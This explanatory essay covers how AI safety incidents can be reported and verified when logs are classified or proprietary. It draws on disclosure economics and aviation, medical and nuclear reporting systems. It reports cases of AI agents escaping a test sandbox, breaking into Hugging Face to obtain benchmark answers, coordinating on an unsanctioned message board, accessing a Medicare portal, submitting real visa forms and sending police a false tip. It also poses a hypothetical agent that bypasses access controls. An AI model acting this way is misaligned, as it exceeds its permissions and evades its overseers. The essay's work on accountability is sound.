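# Reporting and Verifying AI Safety Incidents When the Evidence Is Classified or Proprietary

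## Incidents, near misses and the kinds of secrecy that surround them

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system did harm or overstepped its limits, and passing the record to people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine built reporting systems decades ago, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries for lessons that could apply to AI. Someone other than the author of a report also has to be able to verify it. For AI, that mainly requires the operator's own records, such as logs of the system's actions, the prompts it received and technical details of the model. Governments classify some of those records, and companies keep many of the others secret to protect their trade secrets.

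The problem became pressing in 2026. AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into other organizations' computers during tests or sent false information to public authorities. In three of the cases described below, the developer took weeks or months to tell the affected organization.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim instead define incidents by their effects and include near misses, so their definition covers events that did real-world harm or could have done so. If an agent slips past its limits but damages nothing, the event is an incident under the definition used here but at most a near miss under theirs. The difference matters because many of the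 events of 2026 did little damage.

The narrower term "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that the US standards institute (NIST), the signals intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defense agency (CISA) issued in October 2026. The agencies write "SI control incident" because the current administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence". A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker plants text that the model follows as an instruction (a prompt injection), the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. Control incidents can happen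 in development, testing or ordinary use, with or without an outside victim.

This definition leaves room for judgment because the operator's policies may be "implicit" and the action must be "significant". The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and ask each organization to set its own criteria in the meantime. The party with the most to lose from a report therefore decides first whether anything reportable happened.

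In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cyber incident a computer system or the information on it is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without instruction. A thief who copies a model's files causes only a cyber incident, while an agent that makes an unauthorized payment through an account it legitimately holds may cause only a control incident. NIST has used a similar division in slides on incident response, with AI as the "object" of an attack or the "subject" of a harmful event, though its second category also includes misuse by people.

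The distinction also affects who holds the evidence. The victim of an ordinary break-in usually has useful traces of it. But someone who receives a plausible form or message from an AI agent may have no reason to suspect that anything happened, and only the agent's operator has the log needed to explain it.

Critical safety incident is a legal term. It names the class of event that laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report. California's statute lists four kinds:

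- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

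Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and that no agent breakout so far has clearly met it. Most control incidents will fall well short of it.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) then identified the intruders as its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on a hacking benchmark and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems to obtain the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and OpenAI later let outside investigators examine the models' behavior.

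OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, described several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The May escapes exposed the failure weeks before it harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so they were near misses if judged by harm to outsiders. They were probably also control incidents under the federal definition published five months later.

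The second case concerns a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent entered the portal on 18 June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he said he believed that no personal information had been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Both statements were based on what investigators had found so far, and outsiders had no log to check them against.

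Neither of Anthropic's two cases involved a break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's public website, once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications and learned of them from Anthropic on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

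The other case began in July, when an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a tip website. Anthropic discovered this in late September. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

### What a report is for

A report can warn people at risk, teach others how to prevent a repeat, or help hold someone to account. These uses serve different audiences with different needs.

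A warning is for those who can still be harmed: the owner of the affected system, the maker of any flawed software, and other operators of the same model. They need it quickly and with enough technical detail to act, even if it is incomplete. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI admitted after the Medicare breach that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation.

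Teaching others through incident reports takes longer and reaches a wider audience, including other developers, evaluators and standards bodies, who need to know what caused an incident more than who was involved. They also need many reports, including reports of near misses, because a single odd event reveals little about what usually goes wrong. Hoefer argues for collecting such reports because together they show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in a test but seldom lead to harm.

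Regulators, courts, legislators and injured people use reports to hold someone to account. They need to know who was involved, when events happened and what staff knew at the time. Dates mattered in the Philadelphia case, where police criticized a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip.

It is hard to serve all of these audiences with one document. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because the two goals favor opposite designs. Staff will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Hoefer likewise points out that a candid account of which safeguards failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to the next engineer.

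A partial answer is to use separate channels for different kinds of incident communication. Slides from a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish real-time response with the affected parties, continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, and formal notice to an authority within a set period. They advise against exchanges that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties and against deadlines too short for proper analysis. But if developers discuss a failure only in a channel that regulators cannot use, others may learn from the failure without anyone being held accountable for it.

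Secrecy interferes with warnings, lessons and accountability to different degrees. An operator can often warn a handful of people in confidence. Lessons have to reach many people but can usually leave out the most sensitive details. Accountability tends to depend on the very details the holder wants to keep secret.

### Four grounds for withholding evidence

Governments restrict classified information by law to people who have a security clearance and a need to know it. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. Sharing export-controlled technical data with foreign persons, inside or outside the country, requires authorization. The remaining ground for secrecy covers any detail that would help an attacker, such as an unpatched software flaw. The table summarizes the relevant US law and practice.

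| Ground | Who owns the secret | Who may lift it | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government, even where a contractor wrote the record | The official who classified it, or that official's successor or superior | Loss of clearance and job; up to ten years in prison per count under the main statutes |
| Trade secrecy | The company | The company, whenever it likes; a court can order limited disclosure | Damages and court orders; prison for deliberate theft; publication destroys the secret for good |
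| Export control | Usually a company, while the government controls who may receive the data | The State Department for military items, the Commerce Department for civilian items with military uses | Fines and loss of export rights; up to 20 years in prison for willful violations |
| Detail that helps an attacker | Nobody as such; the maker and users of the flawed system have most at stake | In practice whoever found the flaw, usually once the maker has repaired it | Often no legal penalty; the users whom attackers reach before the repair bear the cost |

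Classification is the most rigid kind of secrecy. A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read a file, and the company whose product failed has no authority to release the record. Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless facts, so a log that gathers thousands of them could itself be classified. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 forbids classifying information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment, but a reader without access cannot tell whether officials obeyed it.

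A company, by contrast, can choose whether to disclose its trade secrets. AI logs contain many of these, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, the design of its monitors, and the text in which the model reasons before acting, which a rival could use to train a similar model. Trade secret law protects only owners who take reasonable steps to keep the secret, so a developer has good reason to require a confidentiality agreement before sharing a log.

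Export control depends on who the recipient is. It may bar an engineer in the developer's own office from seeing data because of nationality and immigration status, even if the data has no secrecy marking and requires no clearance. Frontier developers employ many people from abroad, so some members of an investigation team may be barred from data that their colleagues can see.

Details that could help attackers are the only kind of secret that a fix can make harmless. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI's first statement did not name the product, but an update a week later did.

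The stated grounds for secrecy can hide other motives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves the affected organizations unnamed to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, "and at their request". The request could equally have been about avoiding embarrassment, and a reader cannot tell how much weight each reason carried. On the day Anthropic published, a State Department official and the Philadelphia police had already spoken to the press about their own cases, so the secrecy lasted only as long as the affected organizations wanted it.

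### A test case

In each of these events, the company that held the log could decide how much of it to publish. A hypothetical case shows what happens when a company does not have that choice.

Suppose a US military command runs a commercial AI model as an agent on a classified network. Staff ask it to summarize shortages of spare parts for a combat aircraft, using one set of maintenance records, but some figures are missing. The agent exploits a flaw in a widely sold file-management program to open a second set of records that the command had closed to it, then finishes the summary. Neither the staff nor an attacker told it to do this. A monitor raises the alarm six hours later, and the staff shut the agent down. No data leaves the network.

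This is a control incident. It is also a cyber incident because the agent bypassed an information system's access rules. The log contains classified maintenance records, traces of the network's layout, and two trade secrets: the developer's standing instructions and the model's reasoning. It also includes usable details of how to exploit a program that hospitals and banks run too. Some of the aircraft data would remain export-controlled even if the command declassified it.

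Hardly anyone is both allowed to read this log and able to understand it. The command's security officers have the clearance and the need to know, but they did not build the model and may be unable to explain why it acted that way. The developer's engineers might work that out, but most have no clearance, and export control bars the foreign persons among them. The maker of the file-management program needs only the few lines that show the flaw, but those lines contain classified file names.

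Several parties should still hear about the event. The command's superiors and inspectors need to know that a control failed. The developer needs to know because it sells the same model to other customers, who are also at risk. The software maker needs to know so that it can repair the flaw, although the government may prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own intelligence work. The law governs only some of these notifications, and the October guidance is voluntary. The command whose controls failed decides whether to make the rest.

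Many more people could learn from the event than could read the log. Other developers and agencies would want to know that an agent short of data bypassed an access restriction to get it, how the staff had worded its instructions, how long detection took, and which change stopped the behavior. They would not need the maintenance records for any of this. But an adversary could infer from the six-hour delay how slow the monitoring is, so the command may classify it, and the developer may regard its part of the instructions as a trade secret. Leaving out the developer's name would do little to hide its identity if only a few companies supply models to classified networks.

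Suppose a military command discloses only that an AI agent exceeded its permissions on a defense network and that the command has corrected the cause. Another agency that runs the same model must decide whether to switch it off without knowing whether the fault lay in the network or the model, or whether the correction works.

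## What makes a report believable when the evidence stays hidden

To judge an incident report, even one as short as the military command's announcement, a reader needs answers to four questions:

- Did the event happen as stated?
- Is anything important missing?
- Is the stated cause the right one?
- Did the operator make the fix it claims to have made?

A report can be well corroborated and still incomplete. Hugging Face and OpenAI each confirmed the July break-in, so the basic facts had the support of two companies with different interests. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders could not yet tell, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had received, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before (it had, in late May).

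OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack in August. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that it mostly confirmed what readers already knew and showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He learned far more from an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. A company's omissions can be more serious than those thezvi criticized. The robotaxi company Cruise's first written report on a 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

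A report can also describe a real fix but name the wrong cause. Suppose the command in the test case blames the flaw in the file-management program and installs a patch. An inspector could confirm that the patch works. But if the agent looked for a way around the restriction because its training had rewarded finishing tasks above all else, it will probably find another. Conversely, a developer might correctly trace an incident to badly worded instructions, announce new ones and never put them into use.

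In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers record the actors, causes and responses involved in all safety incidents, and that outside experts verify developers' claims. These categories match the questions about the event, the cause and the fix, but they can't capture what an author chose to leave out. An examiner can compare a stated date with a log, but an ordinary reader has nothing to check an omission against and has to decide what to infer from it.

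### Why silence should count against a company

Economists worked out an answer for sellers and buyers in the early 1980s. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with closed boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may label a box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, an unlabeled box must be empty. The seller foresees this and so labels each box with the true number.

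The argument needs five premises, and each has a counterpart in incident reporting:

- *The seller knows the contents, and buyers know this.* A company with full logs is in this position. A company that kept no logs is not.
- *The seller can prove a statement.* Anyone can count apples, but no third party can verify that a product will make the buyer happy. A log entry is more like the apples, and a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously is more like the happiness.
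- *Proof costs nothing to give or to check.* Publishing a log can cost a company its trade secrets, and reading one takes experts.
- *The seller cannot lie,* though silence and vagueness are allowed.
- *Buyers agree on what is better and think about the seller's motives.* Incident reports have several audiences, and evidence of a very capable model may please investors while it alarms regulators. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) treats uncertainty about what the audience wants as a reason for silence in its own right.

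If the premises hold, companies give up silence in stages, a process economists call unraveling. Suppose each company has a score from 0 to 1 for how good the full record of an incident would make it look, with all scores equally likely. If no company releases its record, the audience rates each one at the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 does better by releasing its record. The companies that are still silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 release theirs too. The average keeps halving until only a company with the worst possible record has nothing to gain from disclosure.

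Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what he calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavorable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom pointed out that for this to work, the buyer must be able to verify not only the data but also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

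He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few items. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A two-page summary of a log with thousands of entries resembles this case, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

Real audiences are less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which some participants could reveal private information to others. The informed participants disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many recipients were not skeptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Audiences for AI incidents get little such feedback because they seldom learn what a silent company was hiding.

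### How an innocent reason for silence gives cover

Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard model for that case, which fits trade secrets well. Suppose releasing a log costs a company c, measured on the same scale as v, because rivals will study it. If companies below some threshold stay silent, the audience rates them at half that threshold. A company at the threshold is indifferent between releasing its log and staying silent, so its own value minus c equals that rating, which puts the threshold at 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst fifth of records hidden, and at 0.5 or more no company releases anything.

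Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm their firm. In the model that grew out of his paper, outsiders do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for uninformed. Smith notes that the same model covers managers who have information but cannot credibly convey it. Secrecy law can put a company in that position.

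Let p be the chance that secrecy law truly bars release, whatever the value of v. A company that is free to release its record does so only if v is above a threshold t. Silent companies then come in two kinds, which the audience cannot tell apart. Those that the law bars make up a share p of all cases and average 0.5. Those that could release but prefer not to make up a share (1 − p)t and average t/2. The audience rates every silent company at the combined average:

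[p/2 + (1 − p)t²/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives

(1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0

The positive solution is t = (√p − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to

t = √p/(1 + √p)

Because all values of v are equally likely, t is also the share of releasable cases that companies hide. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 cases.

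| Chance that law bars release (p) | Cases the law bars | Cases companies choose to hide | Cases released | Share of releasable cases hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 9% |
| 0.04 | 40 | 160 | 800 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 33% |

Even when legal bars are rare, they let many other companies hide bad records. If p is 0.01, ten out of 1,000 companies are legally barred from reporting, and 90 others stay silent too. If only the ten kept silent, the audience would rate silent companies at 0.5, and every company with a worse record would want to join them. As they join, the rating falls until it settles at about 0.09. The ten barred companies get the same low rating however good their records are.

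The cover depends on the audience being unable to tell a genuine legal bar from an excuse. If an official trusted by the audience certified the ten genuine cases, the original logic would apply to the other 90 companies, and they would have to release their records. The certificate would only have to show that the law forbids release.

### Where the assumptions give way

The formula works only if the audience knows p, the rate at which secrecy law really blocks AI incident reports, and outsiders have no good figure for it. If they believe it is 25% when the truth is 1%, ten genuine legal bars shelter 330 companies instead of 90. Companies therefore gain from exaggerating how often the law stops them from reporting. They may also be able to influence p. In the test case, the command whose controls failed may have a say in what to classify.

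The model also assumes that p is unrelated to v. Worse incidents may well involve more secrets. If so, the records that the law bars would look worse on average, and it would be harder to hide other bad records among them. If the barred records had an average v of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the hidden share at p = 0.25 would fall from 33% to about 19%.

Penalties for withholding information can lead to less disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must pay damages if a later investigation shows that they withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, sellers disclosed less often as the damages rose. Buyers receive damages in proportion to what they overpaid, so they are willing to pay a silent seller more, which makes silence more attractive. In the worked example with p at 0.25, expected damages of half the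 overpayment would raise the hidden share from 33% to 39%. A flat fine paid to the state has no such effect, because the audience receives none of it. An expected fine of 0.1 on the scale of v, charged only to companies that were free to release, would cut the hidden share to 24%. Whether a penalty leads to more incident reports therefore depends on who receives the money as well as the amount.

An operator also has less reason to stay silent when an incident may leak. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and could publish without asking OpenAI. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes how, when investors learn bad news on their own, managers can come forward with information showing that things are less bad than feared, and so reveal that they had been withholding it. Leaks are most likely when an incident affects someone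 outside the operator, but in the test case nobody outside the command saw anything.

Some companies also publish bad news that these models predict they would hide. Smith reports the same behavior in earnings forecasts and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candor or may fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Either motive could apply to AI developers, which expect to face the same regulators and customers for years.

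The assumption that lying is banned is the hardest to keep once the evidence is secret. Grossman defended it by arguing that an honest seller would guarantee any statement that buyers could later verify, and that buyers would treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A company's summary of a log that nobody else may read is a statement without a guarantee, so a strictly skeptical audience would ignore it, however detailed, unless something other than the company's word supported it.

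### What can stand in for open evidence

Five arrangements can provide that support without opening the evidence to everyone. They help with different questions.

| Substitute | Did it happen as stated? | Is anything missing? | Is the cause right? | Was the fix made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examiner | Yes | Yes, if the examiner chooses what to read | Yes, with enough expertise | Only if the examiner comes back |
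| Penalties for false reports | Yes, if lies sometimes come to light | Only if omissions count as false | Little, since an honest mistake is not a lie | Yes, if the claim is specific |
| Records fixed in advance | Partly, by ruling out later changes | Partly, once someone opens the record | Little | Little, unless the record covers the fix |
| Corroboration by the affected party | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Seldom |
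| Later release | Yes, but late | Yes, if the record survives whole | Yes, but late | Yes, but late |

An examiner reads the evidence and tells the audience whether the report is right. A confidentiality agreement may be enough for trade secrets, but classified evidence requires a cleared auditor, an independent outsider who is allowed to see it. Examiners are especially useful for finding omissions, because they can come across things that nobody knew to ask about. For example, an outsider would hardly have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents had a message board. Grossman observed that buyers who know which facts matter can ask the seller for them, and that disclosure laws seem more useful where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask".

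However, cheaper checking can leave the audience worse off. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models a sender who decides how much to make public, knowing that the receivers can pay to inspect the facts themselves. When inspection becomes cheaper, the receivers may inspect more often, but the sender may also publish less, and the receivers can end up making worse decisions. A company that lets an examiner inspect its evidence might likewise shorten its own report, which would hurt readers who have only that report.

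Penalties for false reports work best on specific claims, such as "We switched off network access on 3 June", because a claim like "we have strengthened our safeguards" is too vague to be proved false. Penalties also depend on someone eventually seeing the evidence, since a company has little to fear if it expects nobody ever to read the log. Grossman suggests that when quality is too costly to verify, a seller can instead guarantee an outcome that both sides will be able to observe, as a carmaker does with a warranty against breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate its customers if the same failure recurred. Customers would not need to see the log, and the promise would be expensive for a developer that had not made the fix. But customers would have to be able to notice a recurrence, and on a classified network few people could.

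A company can fix a record in advance by lodging it, or a cryptographic commitment to it, before anyone knows whether it will be embarrassing. The company then can't rewrite the record without detection. In the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), adding timestamps to evidence informs the audience directly and can also lead the sender to disclose bad evidence that it would otherwise delay for a long time or never disclose. But a fixed record may have been incomplete or wrong from the start, and it cannot show that the operator understood the cause of the incident.

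The affected party can confirm the parts of an event that it saw. The State Department, for example, could look for Anthropic's 20 visa applications in its own files. Those files would not show why the model had submitted the applications or whether Anthropic had changed anything since, because Anthropic holds that evidence. Corroboration is also less useful when the affected party has its own reasons to play down the event.

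Later release can in principle settle all four questions if someone preserves the record. The prospect of release may also discourage false statements now, although Smith mentions research in which an upcoming public release gives a company a reason to wait before disclosing. How long release takes depends on why the evidence is secret. Details of a software flaw may be safe to publish within weeks of a repair, whereas US classified records of lasting historical value normally open only after 25 years, and companies have no set date for giving up a trade secret. In the test case, the software maker could describe the flaw once customers had patched it. The agency deciding whether to switch off the same model would still have to rely on an examiner, on penalties, or on a record that the command had locked before the alarm.

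## Confidential reporting systems

Near misses often leave no victim to complain, so outsiders learn of them only if the people involved report them. Several industries encourage such reports by promising to protect the people who make them.

In an anonymous system, nobody knows who sent the report, while in a confidential system the office that receives it knows but promises not to disclose the name. A privilege limits how others may use a statement, regardless of who made it, so that courts and employers may not hold it against the speaker. The US military gives this protection to statements made to its crash investigators.

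Each kind of protection has a weakness. An anonymous reporter cannot answer follow-up questions or prove later that they made the report. A confidential reporter depends on the office to keep their identity secret and on laws that keep its files from courts and journalists. A privilege usually covers the reporter's statement but not the facts in it, which an opponent may prove with other evidence.

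### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in poor visibility, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to pilots elsewhere.

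The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA soon concluded that people would not confide in the agency that could suspend their licenses. It therefore asked NASA, which knew aviation but could not punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with FAA funding and NASA staff.

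A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form with a detachable strip for name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They pass accounts of crimes and accidents to the responsible agencies with the names still attached.
2. If the report describes a hazard, they may send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it.
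3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA removes identifying details from the report and returns the strip, with the date of receipt stamped on it. It keeps no copy of the strip.
5. NASA enters selected reports in a public database, merges those about the same event, and destroys the originals.

The system is therefore confidential for a few days or weeks, until NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter. After that it is anonymous, because NASA no longer has the reporter's name. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

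The strip also serves as the reporter's proof of filing. The FAA promises not to use ASRS reports in enforcement, apart from those about crimes and accidents, but it can still learn of a violation from radar or a complaint. It may then record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
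- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA gives up some penalties under this arrangement but none of its own evidence.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Since 1976, NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern that two official charts showed running in different directions, and the FAA committed to correcting the charts.

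NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so any single account may be incomplete or name the wrong cause. The lack of verification matters less because the recipient of an alert can often check the hazard directly. The FAA, for example, could compare its two charts without knowing who had complained or whether the reporter had flown well.

### How Europe, hospitals and nuclear plants do it

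EU Regulation 376/2014 requires reports of aviation events that may pose a significant risk and provides a voluntary channel for other events. Staff have 72 hours to report to their employer or the national authority, and the employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must also send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Authorities may not start proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. This protection does not cover willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Unlike ASRS, the European system requires the employer to investigate itself and report its findings to the authority.

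The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives legal privilege to the accounts of errors that a hospital sends to a patient safety organization, an outside body it chooses from a federal list. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain these accounts or use them in court, but they can still use the patient's medical records, which are not privileged under the Act. Hospitals and plaintiffs have disputed which documents the privilege covers, and in 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that hospitals could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required them to make. AI developers could face the same dispute if they gave a document to a confidential exchange and also needed it to meet a legal reporting duty.

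The evidence that the Act improved learning is modest. In a 2019 study by the health department's inspector general, 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of these, 80% said its feedback had helped to prevent future events, but that figure reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than a measured fall in injuries. National learning came slowly, as the government opened its combined database only in 2019, 14 years after the Act passed.

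US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misled the operators in much the same way, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. INPO collects accounts of such events from its members and circulates them. It also sends teams, partly made up of staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

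INPO offers no immunity. Its members cooperate largely because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, a situation Joseph Rees described in the title of his 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*. But private pressure does not always work. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator shut it down in 1987 after learning that control room staff slept on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left.

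| System | Who reports | Who receives | Protection | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals, voluntarily | NASA | Anonymity after processing; no fine or suspension for inadvertent violations | De-identified accounts |
| EU 376/2014 | Individuals and organizations, partly by duty | Employer, then national authority | No proceedings for most inadvertent violations known only from the report | Summaries and statistics |
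| Patient Safety Act | Hospitals and clinicians, voluntarily | A listed private organization | Privilege in court | Combined data |
| INPO | Nuclear plant operators, as members | INPO | Confidentiality within the industry | Very little |

### Can the public demand the reports?

A promise of confidentiality offers little protection if anyone can obtain the report from the government by requesting it. In the United States, whether they can depends on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from others.

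The leading case concerned INPO's reports. INPO gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that it did not pass them on, and a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for them in 1984. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992) the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Commission, holding that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The court gave less protection to information that companies had to provide, keeping an older test under which an agency had to show, for example, that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm in order to withhold it.

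The Supreme Court removed the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for each store's food stamp revenue. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information is confidential without that assurance.

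An AI developer could probably rely on both decisions if it reported an incident to a federal agency in confidence. It would help if the agency promised confidentiality in writing before receiving the report, and the developer would have to avoid publishing the same details elsewhere. Some uncertainty remains because Congress in 2016 required agencies to foresee actual harm from disclosure before they withhold a record, and judges have disagreed about what this means for commercial information. Exemption 4 does not cover an agency's own records. In the test case, the command wrote much of the log, so keeping those parts secret would depend on classification.

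### The case for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal promise to reduce or waive penalties for those who report under stated conditions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends a trial of one for AI, along with mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious events. The argument depends on several premises, and AI companies differ from pilots on nearly all of them.

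Confidential reporting systems rest on the premise that insiders know of dangers outsiders cannot see, and this premise is strong for AI. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from the developers, the companies their agents broke into, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. But a safe harbor cannot lead developers to report incidents they have not noticed. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to Philadelphia police.

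Fear of punishment keeps insiders silent. A pilot, for example, can lose income if their license is suspended. But an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars may worry less about a regulator's fine than about lawsuits, lost customers and what rivals would learn.

The FAA can promise to protect people who report an ordinary airspace violation from most of the penalties they fear, because it controls those penalties and can waive them. No single body could offer the same protection to an AI developer, which may face action from federal agencies, state attorneys general, foreign regulators and private plaintiffs over the same event.

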